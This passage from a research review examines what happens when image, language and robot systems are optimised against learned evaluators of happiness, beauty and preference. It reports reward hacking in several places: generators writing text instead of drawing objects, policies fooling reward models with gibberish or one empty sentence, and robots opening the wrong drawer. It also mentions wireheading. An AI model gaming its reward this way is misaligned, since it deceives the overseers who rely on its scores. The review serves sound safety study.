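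Gupta and colleagues then added a class of fooling images, as in 2014, but retrained only the last layer of each network. They concluded that retraining with such a class gives no meaningful protection, which is too strong. AlexNet's median confidence in patterned pictures fell only to 84.0%, whereas Nguyen and colleagues had trained a whole new network and got the median down to 11.7%. Even with one retrained layer, ResNet-50's median for raw pixels dropped from 79.5% to 2.6%. The dots still fooled all three networks, but that search had three times as many attempts as before.

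These results might be due to softmax, which forces even a nearly blank image into one of the available classes. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, does not have this constraint. It gives any picture and caption a similarity score, which is about 0.3 for a good match and rarely much higher. With the caption "a photo of a happy person", it could serve as a happiness detector.

Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, searched for a single image that CLIP would match with many captions. Their captions were the titles of ten famous paintings, including the *Mona Lisa* and *Guernica*, and at each step they changed the image to raise its lowest matching score. The real paintings scored between 0.27 and 0.33 for their own titles, while one unrecognisable image scored about 0.54 for all ten.

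Another image, made for 25 ImageNet classes, outscored 99.92% of the real photographs in those classes. On average, it also outscored 87.3% of the photographs in the 975 classes that the search had not targeted. Two newer models of the same type, BLIP and SigLIP, were vulnerable too.

Freiberger and colleagues traced this to a gap between the way CLIP represents pictures and the way it represents text. Real pictures never align perfectly with their captions, so an image that is not a real picture can score higher than they do. When the researchers narrowed the gap, the old image outscored only 3.2% of the photographs, but a new search on the adjusted model found one that outscored 63.2%.

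A fooling image can look like an ordinary picture. In *FoCLIP*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) altered a picture of sunflowers to raise its CLIP scores for the same ten titles, with a penalty to keep the pixel values in a normal range. They describe the result as nearly as clear as the original, yet it scored as high as 0.709 for the *Mona Lisa*. The altered pictures' scores depended heavily on colour. In a further test on ImageNet photographs, converting the altered versions to greyscale cut their scores by 63.2% on average, against 8.5% for the originals. Chen and colleagues used this difference to detect altered pictures with 91% accuracy, but they had no evidence that the method would work on images made by other kinds of search.

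In *SPOOK*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) applied the dot search to OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and to DINOv3, which learns from images without captions or labels. They started from a white image and changed fewer than 1% of its colour values. For OpenCLIP, 94.1% of the images matched their intended ImageNet caption better than any of the other 999. The images' average similarity score was 0.33, compared with 0.27 for real photographs of what the caption described. For DINOv3, the target was the average representation of 50 real photographs of a class, and 85.8% of the images matched their intended class better than any other. Because these are similarity scores, they show that the images rank highly but don't measure the models' certainty.

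The success came from the optimisation, because images with the same number of dots in random places came top only 0.1% of the time, which is chance. Starting from random static instead of a white image also reduced success to about chance.

Unlike the patterned pictures of 2014, these images almost never transferred to other models. Images made for OpenCLIP matched their targets only 0.6% of the time in DINOv3, and only 1.1% of the time even in a version of OpenCLIP that divides pictures into larger patches. This suggests that the dots exploit peculiarities of one model more than patterns that are informative about real objects. In a small test, ordinary JPEG compression cut the images' success rate on OpenCLIP from 93.8% to 14.1%. Gupta and colleagues compressed the images after the search had finished, so a search that scored compressed images from the start might find images that survive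 it better.

### Whether larger models resist better

The best evidence on the effect of model size comes from three sizes of DINOv3 tested in the same way. The dotted images ranked first for 96.5% of targets with the small model, 85.8% with the medium one and 72.5% with the large one. Larger models did better, but even the largest failed on nearly three targets in four. All three had the same limit of 50,000 attempts, and a longer search might narrow the difference between them.

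The other comparisons do not separate the effect of size from the effect of design. ViT-B/16 has more parameters than AlexNet or ResNet-50 and was the easiest of the three to fool with raw pixels, but it is also the only transformer. All of these networks are small by current standards, and none of the experiments tested the large general-purpose models that developers now use to judge pictures and text.

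### Errors that everyone can see

In all of these experiments, researchers can tell that the search has gone wrong because people agree about what a digit, a spaniel or the *Mona Lisa* looks like, and can see that coloured dots are not a spaniel. The experiments therefore give strong evidence that classifiers can be confident about labels that are clearly wrong, but almost no evidence about how confident they are when people disagree about the right label.

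Restricting the search to realistic inputs might bring it closer to disputed cases. Researchers often picture real photographs as a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible images. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) lists several earlier papers that explained adversarial examples as inputs that lie off this surface, based mostly on synthetic data and small data sets. The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) describes this explanation as unsettled and cites work that rejected it.

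Kindermans and Staats (2022, *When adversarial examples are excusable*) studied classifier errors on an artificial visual task with a known boundary between the classes. Ordinary test errors were mostly near that boundary, on examples that people also found difficult. Adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. When they restricted the search for adversarial examples to the data manifold, adversarial errors fell by 90%, and those that remained were mostly near the boundary.

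People disagree about whether some lives are happy, so the concept has no agreed boundary. If the same result held for happiness, a search limited to realistic situations would find much less nonsense, and a larger share of the remaining errors would be cases people disagree about. One artificial task is weak evidence for this prediction. To test it, researchers would need an optimiser that searches among believable lives instead of pixels, and several people to label the results independently.

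## Experiments with happiness, well-being and beauty as the target

Few experiments use a target that people could reasonably disagree about. The closest ones concern smiling faces, how pleasant people find a video, and how beautiful they find a picture.

### Labels that fit two concepts

Aligned AI, a company where Stuart Armstrong led the research, built an image benchmark called HappyFaces. Every labelled picture of a smiling face has the word "HAPPY" written across it, and every labelled picture of an unsmiling face has the word "SAD". A classifier could therefore fit the labels equally well by detecting the expression or by reading the word. The labelled set contains no images that would distinguish the two methods, such as an unsmiling face marked "HAPPY". Aligned AI thought an ordinary network might well rely on the word, because it is more prominent than the expression.

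In the AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong called this a toy model of wireheading, in which a system gets its reward by tampering with the signal. An AI rewarded for "happy" images might gain the ability to change the text and then produce unsmiling faces marked "HAPPY".

The benchmark also includes unlabelled pictures, and in some of them the word and the face conflict. The share that conflict is called the mix rate. An algorithm has to use the labelled and unlabelled pictures to produce two classifiers, one for expressions and one for words, without information about which unlabelled pictures conflict. A person could then look at a conflicting picture and say which classifier was intended.

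In the test pictures, all four combinations of word and face are equally common, so half of the pictures conflict. An algorithm that has learned nothing about the conflict can still reach 75% accuracy by getting the matching half right and guessing the rest. The best accuracy Aligned AI reported at a mix rate of 10% was 92.5%, which requires at least 85% accuracy on the conflicting pictures. Across mix rates from 0% to 30%, the best normalised area under the curve was 0.903, where 1 is perfect.

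Aligned AI compared its own methods with DivDis, the method introduced in *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022). DivDis trains several classifiers that all fit the labels but whose answers on the unlabelled data are as independent as possible. A few extra labels then show which classifier to keep. DivDis works best at a mix rate of around 50%, where a smiling face is as likely to carry "SAD" as "HAPPY". At 10%, the word and the face still agree in nine pictures out of ten, so the two correct classifiers are far from independent.

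A commenter objected that HappyFaces is a clustering task. An algorithm could sort the unlabelled pictures into four groups by appearance, then use the labelled pictures to identify the smiling "HAPPY" group and the unsmiling "SAD" group. That leaves the smiling "SAD" group and the unsmiling "HAPPY" group. One classifier would count the first as happy and the second as sad, and the other classifier would do the reverse. The commenter did not expect this simple method to win, because the clustering step ignores the labels. But if it did badly, that might be a sign that developers need more than two classifiers to prepare for every way the data could split.

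The objection is fair, since the designers chose the two features in advance. Armstrong said that counting only two features is a human judgement. His example was a set of pictures that show either two zeros, one above the other, or two ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a classifier could also use each curve of each digit. Which features matter depends on which ones stop occurring together in the unlabelled data. If those data include a zero above a one, that is a reason for the algorithm to treat the top and bottom digits as separate features.

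For happiness, the unlabelled data would therefore have to include cases on which the accounts of happiness differ, such as the permanent bliss drug.

Armstrong also discussed an AI trained on videos of happy people. The rule that fits the training data best is "videos of happy people", so a strong optimiser might fill the universe with such videos. He believes the next most natural rule is about real people being happy, and that an AI with a good model of the world could find it fairly easily, though he said he had not proved this. Even if he is right, "real people being happy" could still refer to happiness under any of the philosophers' accounts.

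HappyFaces tests whether an algorithm detects that its labels have two meanings. Both meanings are clear, because anyone can read the word or see the smile. The benchmark also has no optimiser searching for high scores. It therefore provides evidence about underspecified labels, but very little about concepts whose boundaries people dispute.

### What a smile reveals

Even if a person chooses the expression classifier, it recognises smiles rather than happiness. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a review of research on faces and feelings, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues concluded that people smile when happy more often than chance would predict. However, expressions of happiness vary a great deal between cultures, situations, and even people in the same situation. The same facial movements can also accompany different emotions.

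Suppose that people are happy half the time, and that they smile in 40% of their happy moments and 10% of the others. Even a perfect smile detector would then be wrong about happiness in 20% of the moments it picked out, and it would miss 60% of happy moments.

Since 2025, researchers have trained models that match human experts at recognising 40 categories of emotion in faces. Image generators made the faces, so nobody in the pictures felt anything. The models' accuracy shows how well they agree with the experts' labels, but not whether those labels would match what real people with the same expressions feel.

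### Predicting how viewers feel

In *How Would The Viewer Feel?*, Mazeika, Tang and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by asking people what they felt while watching short videos. For the first of two datasets, an average of 13 people watched each of 61,046 silent clips and rated how strongly they felt each emotion they chose from a list of 27. The researchers kept the whole spread of answers as the label, because people often react differently to the same clip.

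The best model's top prediction was among the viewers' three strongest emotions for 68.9% of the test clips. Guessing at random would score 11.1%, and always answering "amusement" would score 35.7%. The model did much better than either baseline, but this measure does not show whether it can detect when viewers disagree.

The second dataset is closer to an evaluator of well-being. Nine people compared two clips and said which was more pleasant, and Mazeika and colleagues kept the pair only if at least eight agreed. The finished dataset covers 26,670 clips. A model learns to give each clip a single score, f, so that the probability that the second clip is more pleasant is

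1 / (1 + e^(−(f₂ − f₁)))

The best model ranked 86.7% of the pairs correctly, where chance is 50%. It put lists of three or four clips in exactly the right order 44.6% of the time, where chance is 17%. Most of this ability came from earlier training to recognise actions in videos. Without that training, it ranked only 63.4% of the pairs correctly.

The agreement rule makes the labels cleaner but removes most disputed cases. Suppose 60% of people find one clip more pleasant than another. If nine people judge the pair independently, at least eight will agree only about 7% of the time. A pair on which 95% of people agree would pass about 93% of the time. The model is therefore rarely trained on a pair that divides people, and when it is, the label does not record the disagreement.

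The researchers removed the ambiguity from the labels on purpose, so training rewards the model for being certain, as it does with any classifier whose labels are never ambiguous. The 86.7% accuracy also applies only to pairs on which nearly everyone agrees.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether viewers' reported joy could predict which of two clips they found more pleasant. Predictions based on joy alone were right for 51% of pairs, about the same as chance, while predictions based on all 27 emotions were right for 89.6%. This suggests that a detector for one happy emotion would be a poor measure of even short-term pleasantness. It doesn't show that joy is unimportant, because the researchers chose the pairs partly for evoking similar emotions.

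Pleasantness is also only one account of well-being. Mazeika and colleagues justify using it by citing utilitarian philosophers such as Henry Sidgwick, who defended a hedonist view. A clip lasts about 14 seconds, and the score measures the viewer's feelings, not the lives of the people on screen. The raters were online workers who may not represent other cultures, and the researchers advised against using the data in real products.

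They hoped, however, that such predictions could improve on the signals that video recommenders use, such as watch time. A recommender that picked clips by predicted pleasantness would be optimising against this evaluator. The study measures accuracy on existing clips and does not search for the highest-scoring clip.

None of these studies of faces or videos optimises hard against an evaluator of human happiness, so they cannot show what such a search would find. Two other kinds of experiment combine a strong search with a vague target, either the preferences that language models express or a learned score for beauty.

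### Searching for what a language model prefers

In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), Richard Ren, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues studied what they call the functional well-being of language models. By this they mean that a model behaves as though some experiences are good for it and others bad, whether or not it is conscious. The study covered 56 models (Gioino, *Fortune*, 2026).

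The researchers made models choose between pairs of options, then searched for inputs that the models would choose over almost anything else. They call these inputs "euphorics". To make the image versions, they started from random noise and used gradient descent to adjust the pixels of a 256-by-256 picture. The results still look like noise to people, but when models were asked what the images showed, their answers included kittens, smiley faces, and a smiling woman holding a laughing baby.

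In the search for text, by contrast, reinforcement learning produced a scene that most people would also recognise as happy, with warm sunlight, children laughing nearby, fresh bread and the company of friends. By human standards, the models' mistake was ranking it too highly. In contrived tests, models chose a euphoric text over saving a human life.

An evaluator of human happiness could likewise recognise a happy scene correctly but score it far too highly. A reviewer who checked only whether the top-scoring text described something happy would miss this failure.

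But the target in these experiments is the model's own choices, not human happiness, so there is no separate set of correct answers that those choices could get wrong. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) examines how Ren and colleagues describe what they measure. They follow the psychologist Daniel Kahneman in defining "experienced utility" as the felt quality of an experience, but remain agnostic about whether the models feel anything.

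The researchers point out that euphorics also make models report feeling better and respond in a more positive tone, although the search used only the models' choices. They take this as evidence that the different measures reflect the same thing. The images may have this effect for a simpler reason. If a model processes an image as kittens and smiley faces, we should expect it to answer cheerfully whether or not the image improves its well-being.

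### Training image generators to be beautiful

People also disagree about beauty, and researchers have optimised learned beauty scores many times. The most common scoring model is the LAION aesthetics predictor, which Christoph Schuhmann released in 2022. It is a linear model, trained on 176,000 human ratings, that uses CLIP's representation of a picture to predict how people would rate it from 1 to 10.

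*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) used the beauty score as the reward for Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures by gradually removing noise from random static. The prompts were the names of 45 common animals. As the score rose, the model shifted from realistic pictures to artistic drawings. In one test with the prompt "wolf", the average score rose from 5.95 to 6.63.

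The highest-rated pictures in the predictor's training data were mostly artworks, so the generator's shift to drawings matched something the raters liked. People may disagree about whether a drawing of a wolf is more beautiful than a photograph, and someone who wanted a photograph would consider the change a failure.

Further training does more obvious damage. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark et al., 2023) used the predictor's gradients to adjust the generator, which raised the score with far fewer pictures than reinforcement learning needed. The pictures improved at first, but with every method tested, the generator eventually produced high-scoring images that were very similar to one another.

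Black and colleagues also saw their generators deteriorate, so for their example pictures they hand-picked the last version before each decline. Those examples therefore show the effects of moderate optimisation. When they rewarded images for being hard to compress, which is a precisely defined target, the generator ended up making pure noise.

Another of their tests produced a real version of the failure that HappyFaces was designed to study. They asked an image generator for a certain number of animals and scored the results with a model that describes pictures. The generator learned to write something like the number on the picture instead of drawing the right number of animals. One picture showed eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas". The scoring model treated the text as if it were the picture's content, and optimisation exploited this error without anyone pointing it out.

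*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines reward hacking in image generation as scores rising while people judge the images to be worse or to contain undesirable patterns. The noise and the mislabelled turtles clearly fit this definition, but the drawings are harder to classify because the definition depends on people agreeing about which images are worse.

The generator in these experiments started from realistic pictures and moved away from them gradually, so it produced a style that only some people like before it produced images that hardly anyone would defend. Searches that start from random pixels usually produce nonsense first. This observation comes from a few examples, and neither study measured how much people disagreed at each stage.

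### Whose beauty the score measures

In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) audited the LAION predictor by running it on about 330,000 images of art from the Metropolitan Museum in New York and the website WikiArt. Researchers often treat a score of 6.5 as the threshold for a high-quality image.

| Works | Median score | Number scoring 6.5 or more |
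|---|---|---|
| Edouard Cortès | 7.09 | 208 of 214 |
| Antoine Blanchard | 6.94 | 168 of 170 |
| Pablo Picasso | 5.51 | 1 of 762 |
| Abstract paintings on WikiArt | 4.94 | 0 of 4,968 |
| Islamic art at the Metropolitan | 4.56 | 0 of 13,054 |
| Greek and Roman art at the Metropolitan | 4.29 | 0 of 30,011 |

Cortès and Blanchard painted realistic street scenes of Paris. The predictor also gave higher scores to realistic landscapes and portraits, especially by Western and Japanese artists. The audit traced the predictor's training ratings mainly to English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts. Some of the museum's works may have scored low because the predictor rates photographs of objects, such as vases and armour, below flat pictures.

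With reinforcement learning, the generator's animal pictures reached an average score of 7.4, according to figures that Clark and colleagues got from Black's team. That is above the median for Cortès and far above nearly every Picasso on WikiArt. Because the score is a single number, it doesn't show that anyone might disagree with this ranking. A picture that everybody rates 6 could get the same score as one that half of people rate 10 and half rate 2.

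The predictor has also influenced what generators learn before they are optimised against it as a reward. Developers trained early versions of Stable Diffusion on images that it had selected. Among these images, those scoring at least 6.5 were more likely to have captions mentioning women, and less likely to have captions mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people. More ratings from the same groups would help the predictor reproduce their taste, but not represent anyone else's.

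### Newer generators and judges

Researchers still use the LAION score as a reward and still see the same problems. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) treats overoptimisation and loss of variety as the two main failures to measure. Its examples from two earlier methods come from versions of the generator saved before a "significant collapse".

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained a more recent generator, Janus-Pro, with several kinds of reward, including the Human Preference Score (HPS), a version of CLIP trained on people's choices between pictures. Training on HPS raised that score and the LAION beauty score, but the pictures became oversaturated and matched their prompts less well. The researchers plotted only the first 1,200 steps of HPS training because the scores began to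 collapse soon afterwards.

Every reward tested also allowed distorted objects, such as duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. Combining HPS with an object detector made training more stable but did not remove the distortions.

Hong and colleagues then tested whether the evaluators could detect these faults, using 202 pairs of pictures, each with one clean and one distorted picture. The LAION predictor scored the clean picture higher in only 84 pairs (42%), and HPS did so in 108 (53%). ImageReward, the best of the existing evaluators, reached 68% if a tie counts as half. The researchers selected this small set themselves, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. Still, if an evaluator detects distorted limbs no better than chance, optimising a generator for its scores does almost nothing to prevent them.

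Training on HPS also improved Janus-Pro's results on WISE, a separate benchmark for image generators, raising its realism score from 0.36 to 0.45 and its aesthetic score from 0.38 to 0.61. The starting model was weak, with only about a billion parameters, so training could increase the reward by correcting the model's real faults as well as by exploiting the reward's mistakes.

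## Experiments that optimise against language and robot reward models

In the image experiments, people had to look at the pictures to notice that they had got worse. Tracking a decline over an optimisation run can take thousands of such judgements, so language model researchers usually measure quality with a second score.

### A second score kept out of training

In the standard design, researchers train a policy to raise its score from an ordinary reward model, called the proxy. A more trusted measure, called the gold score, rates the same answers but has no effect on the training. Overoptimisation begins when the gold score starts to fall while the proxy score keeps rising.

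Gao and colleagues used this design in 2022, and much later work builds on their result. Human judgements cost too much to collect in the numbers they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It scored both answers in each of 100,000 pairs, and they marked the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They trained proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n selection and by reinforcement learning. Gold scores are scaled so that 0 is the language model's average before optimisation and one unit is one standard deviation.

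With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell. Two simple formulas fit the curves well:

gold score for best-of-n = d(α − βd)

gold score for reinforcement learning = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The researchers fitted α and β separately for each method and proxy. Roughly, α is how fast the gold score rises at first, and β is how fast the gains shrink as d grows.

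### Where the gold score peaks

The best-of-n curve has a slope of α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/(2β), the distance, as the maximum score.) The gold score falls back to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large.

For reinforcement learning, the slope of the gold score is α − β log d − β. The score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals βd. It returns to zero when d is e times its value at the peak, which makes the KL divergence about 7.4 times its value there.

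The table uses invented coefficients, with α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, and α = 0.6 and β = 0.2 for reinforcement learning.

| KL divergence (nats) | 1 | 4 | 6.25 | 25 | 54.6 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold score, best-of-n | 0.80 | 1.20 | 1.25 | 0 | out of reach | out of reach |
| Gold score, reinforcement learning | 0.60 | 0.92 | 1.04 | 1.39 | 1.48 | 1.39 |

In this example, best-of-n peaks when it chooses among about 1,400 answers. It would lose all its gains only at about 200 billion answers, which is too many to generate in practice. Reinforcement learning improves more slowly per nat but reaches a higher peak, as it did in the real experiments. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike.

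The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 (about 10 nats). The formula for reinforcement learning is less certain. It implies an infinitely steep rise at the start, so it can't be exact there. The researchers found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" interprets part of α as the effect of regressional Goodhart, and β mostly as the effect of extremal Goodhart. Independent, normally distributed error would never make the gold score fall, so something else must cause the decline. In the paper's example, longer answers are always better in the training data, so a proxy may learn that longer is better without limit. This interpretation of the curves is plausible, but the experiments did not test it separately.

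### Larger reward models and more data

Larger proxies could be optimised further before the gold score began to fall. For reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted every size of proxy, while β fell smoothly as the proxies grew. A small fall in β moves the peak a long way, because β is in the exponent of the formula for the peak. In the invented example, lowering β by a tenth, from 0.20 to 0.18, moves the peak from about 55 nats to 106 and raises the best gold score by a quarter.

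More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did hardly better than chance. Using four times as many different comparisons gave a clear improvement, while training four times on the same ones made no difference. The coefficients varied less regularly with the amount of data than with proxy size, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the amount of data.

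The researchers also suspected that two proxies with the same loss on the held-back comparisons would be equally robust, whatever their size and training data. If so, developers could predict robustness from an ordinary test, but the evidence was weak. Making the policy larger, from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters, hardly changed the KL divergence at which the gold score peaked. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less. The researchers tested only these two sizes, so the results may not hold for others.

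### The gold score is also a model

The paper illustrates best-of-n selection with the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, a proxy with 12 million parameters gave its highest score to "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it gave its highest score to an answer about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it gave its highest score to an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold model therefore scored the pothole answer above "A sponge", although a sponge is the usual answer.

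One riddle is weak evidence, and the curves are averages over many questions, but the riddle shows what the gold score can miss. If the proxy and the gold model both overrate an answer, the experiment counts it as an improvement. Gao and colleagues say their study's main limitation is this gap between the labels and what people actually want.

The labels also did not express uncertainty, so a pair of answers whose gold scores differed by 0.01 got the same kind of label as a pair whose scores differed by 3. A happiness experiment built this way could measure how far a proxy's rating of the permanent bliss drug departs from one model's rating, but it could not show that people disagree about the drug.

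Later studies used other gold scores. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, and used GPT-4's judgements as the gold score. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these results, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. In a medical test in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward came from a list of grading criteria. The gold score peaked at 31.2% and then fell, while the proxy score climbed to 72%.

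Accuracy is a better gold score where questions have known answers. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports on a model trained for legal reasoning. Between the 15th and 45th training steps, its reward rose while its correct answers fell from 42 to 28 out of 84. The KL divergence was then only about 0.007, but training logs often average this figure over tokens, so the divergence over whole answers may have been larger. By the end of training, answers were 86 words longer on average and had more citations and legal jargon, and accuracy had fallen by 43 percentage points.

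A rise followed by a fall is common but not inevitable, so Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) overstate the case when they call the eventual decline a "structural guarantee" in their survey of the field, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the counterexample of a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount. It still ranks answers perfectly, so choosing the top one does no harm. The paper also lists other possible curves, including steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement.

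### Gibberish that outscored GPT-5

Gao and colleagues' proxy reward models were small and are now old. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) tested a reward model with 8 billion parameters that had ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write text that the reward model would score highly, and they let the search produce unreadable text. The search used only the reward model's scores, not its internals.

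The finished attack generated eight responses to each of 100 prompts. All 800 scored higher than the answer that OpenAI's GPT-5 gave to the same prompt. One prompt was to write a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The winning response was a jumble of repeated programming terms, punctuation and fragments of several languages.

| Text | Average score | Share that beat GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
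| GPT-5's answers | +17.48 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| Attack before training | −18.15 | 1.1% |
| Attack after training | +43.78 | 100% |

Developers usually train reward models so that the difference between two answers' scores gives the probability that people prefer one to the other, using the same formula that Mazeika and colleagues used for video clips. Under this formula, a 26.3-point lead for the gibberish implies odds of about 260 billion to one that people would prefer it.

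The high scores came from directed search, because distance from the training data was not enough to produce them. Random tokens are very unlike anything people write, and the reward model correctly scored them far below GPT-5's answers. The attack before training is a second control, because it produced scrambled text in the same way and also scored badly.

Text may still need to be far from the training data to fool the reward model. The training data presumably contained nothing like the winning gibberish, so training would not have corrected its high score. But most strange text seems to score low, and a search finds the exceptions. None of the 800 random texts beat GPT-5, so such exceptions are probably rarer than about one in 270. There could still be an enormous number of them among all possible texts, and a test on random text could miss them all.

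In a second version of the attack, which averaged +33.64, the score jumped near the end of the response instead of rising steadily with length. The first seven-eighths scored about +7 on average, and the last eighth took the score above +30. The attack also worked on a reward model built on Qwen, a different family of language models, where the two versions averaged +16.86 and +14.81, compared with +8.12 for GPT-5.

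Zhang and colleagues deliberately tried to break the reward model, and they switched off the KL divergence penalty that usually keeps a policy close to its starting point. They show that a search can find inputs that break it, but not that ordinary training would. They report no human ratings, although the published examples are clear enough without them. They also say Gao and colleagues found that overoptimisation gets worse with larger reward models and more data, when Gao and colleagues found the opposite.

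### Scores for steps of reasoning

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Developers use these models to train language models on mathematics, where accuracy can serve as the gold score. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested two kinds. Skywork estimates the chance that a partial solution will lead to the right answer. Qwen identifies the first mistake, and a solution's overall score is its lowest step score.

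They trained a small language model (1.5 billion parameters) on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The only reward came from the process reward model.

| Process reward model | Reward after training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork (1.5 billion parameters) | above 0.8 | 3–4% at best |
| Qwen (7 billion parameters) | 1.0 | 0% |

The competition sets 30 problems a year, so 3–4% is about one problem. With Skywork, the policy learned to write elaborate but faulty solutions. With Qwen, it reached a perfect reward score within 100 training steps by always writing the same sentence, which said it would solve the problem step by step. That sentence has no mistakes because it contains no mathematics. A happiness evaluator that looked for signs of distress could fail in the same way, by giving its top score to people under general anaesthetic.

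Tiwari and colleagues then tested how much of the Skywork reward came from style. On problems from the 2025 competition, the untrained model's solutions scored 0.246 on average and the trained model's scored 0.641. When the researchers reworded the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics, the average fell to 0.472, a loss of 43% of the gain. The remaining gain doesn't show that reasoning improved, because the model had solved almost none of its training problems.

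This result contrasts with an earlier test, which had suggested that style hardly mattered. When the researchers reworded ordinary solutions, the scores of a larger Skywork model changed by only 0.02 on average. The different model sizes may explain part of the difference between the tests. We would also expect a difference if optimisation selects the particular phrasings that an evaluator overrates, because those phrasings could be too rare in ordinary solutions to affect the average.

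A third test used gradients to search for 100 tokens that would raise the scores of faulty solutions. The tokens raised the smaller Skywork model's score from 0.24 to 0.95, and still worked on problems from another year. They hardly affected the larger Skywork model, and they lowered Qwen's score. Qwen's result was misleading, because Qwen was the model that failed completely in reinforcement learning. Resistance to one kind of search is therefore poor evidence of resistance to another.

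The policy in these experiments was too weak to solve many competition problems, so it had little chance to earn reward with correct solutions. A stronger policy might have improved before it began to exploit the reward. The gradient search used only eight solutions at a time. Tiwari and colleagues don't say whether their reinforcement learning included a KL penalty.

### Robots that open the wrong drawer

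Developers also train robots on learned rewards. A visual reward model takes camera images of a robot at work, along with the instruction, and scores the result. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots against such models and used the simulator's record of events as the gold measure.

In one task, a robot had to open the middle of several drawers. It initially succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the upper drawer instead in 14.1%. The researchers then trained it using rewards from one of two reward models, Robometer or RoboReward-8B, or from the simulator's record of how far the middle drawer had opened.

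| Reward | Change in success (percentage points) | Change in wrong-drawer failures (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's record | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The robot became more successful, which differs from the usual pattern of overoptimisation. A developer who watched only the success rate would miss the increase in one specific mistake.

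Robometer would also have passed an ordinary accuracy test. Given a randomly chosen success and failure, it scored the success higher 85% of the time. But in most failures the robot achieved little, which made them easy to recognise. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time. These failures had little effect on the overall figure because they made up just 17% of all failures.

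Luo and colleagues explain the increase with the exponential weighting used in the example of the dinner, the television and the bliss drug. Under weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is higher than the average for everything it can replace, even if genuine successes score higher. Robometer gave successes an average of 0.64, attempts on the wrong drawer 0.61 and all attempts 0.32, so the remaining failures averaged about 0.18. If every attempt scored its group's average, optimisation with λ = 0.5 would raise successes from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer attempts from 14% to 23%, and the other failures would become less common. The actual figures after training were about 27% and 25%.

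The rule needs only the untrained robot's attempts, so the researchers could apply it before training. In a second task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube and ignore a decoy. It chose a cube by position, so decoy stacks mainly replaced correct ones. In one of three arrangements, Robometer gave decoy stacks a higher average score (0.67) than correct ones (0.55), and the researchers predicted that training would go wrong only there. Training raised decoy stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two. The rule was right in all nine sets of training runs, and the researchers had made seven of the predictions in advance.

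Harder optimisation can make success decline again. In some runs, the robot could choose only among 24 fixed patterns of behaviour. Under one training method, it concentrated on the highest-scoring patterns, wrong-drawer failures became dominant, and success fell.

The main effect also appeared on a real robot arm, in 120 trials of each kind of policy. Policies trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, compared with 8.3% before training and 10.0% after training on the simulator's record. In another test, the researchers changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, and Robometer still gave higher scores for opening the middle one. It evidently responded more to a drawer opening than to which drawer the instruction named. Rescoring each attempt on images with the other drawers put back in place largely removed the problem.

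These experiments cover two simple tasks with fairly small policies. The researchers knew which mistake to look for, and their check requires somebody to label every attempt as a success, a wrong object or another failure. People would disagree about some of the labels for happiness. The rule itself doesn't depend on labels. It implies that if an evaluator scores people on the permanent bliss drug well above average, even mild optimisation will increase the number of people on the drug, although the evaluator may score people at a wedding higher still.

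### Exploits that people can read

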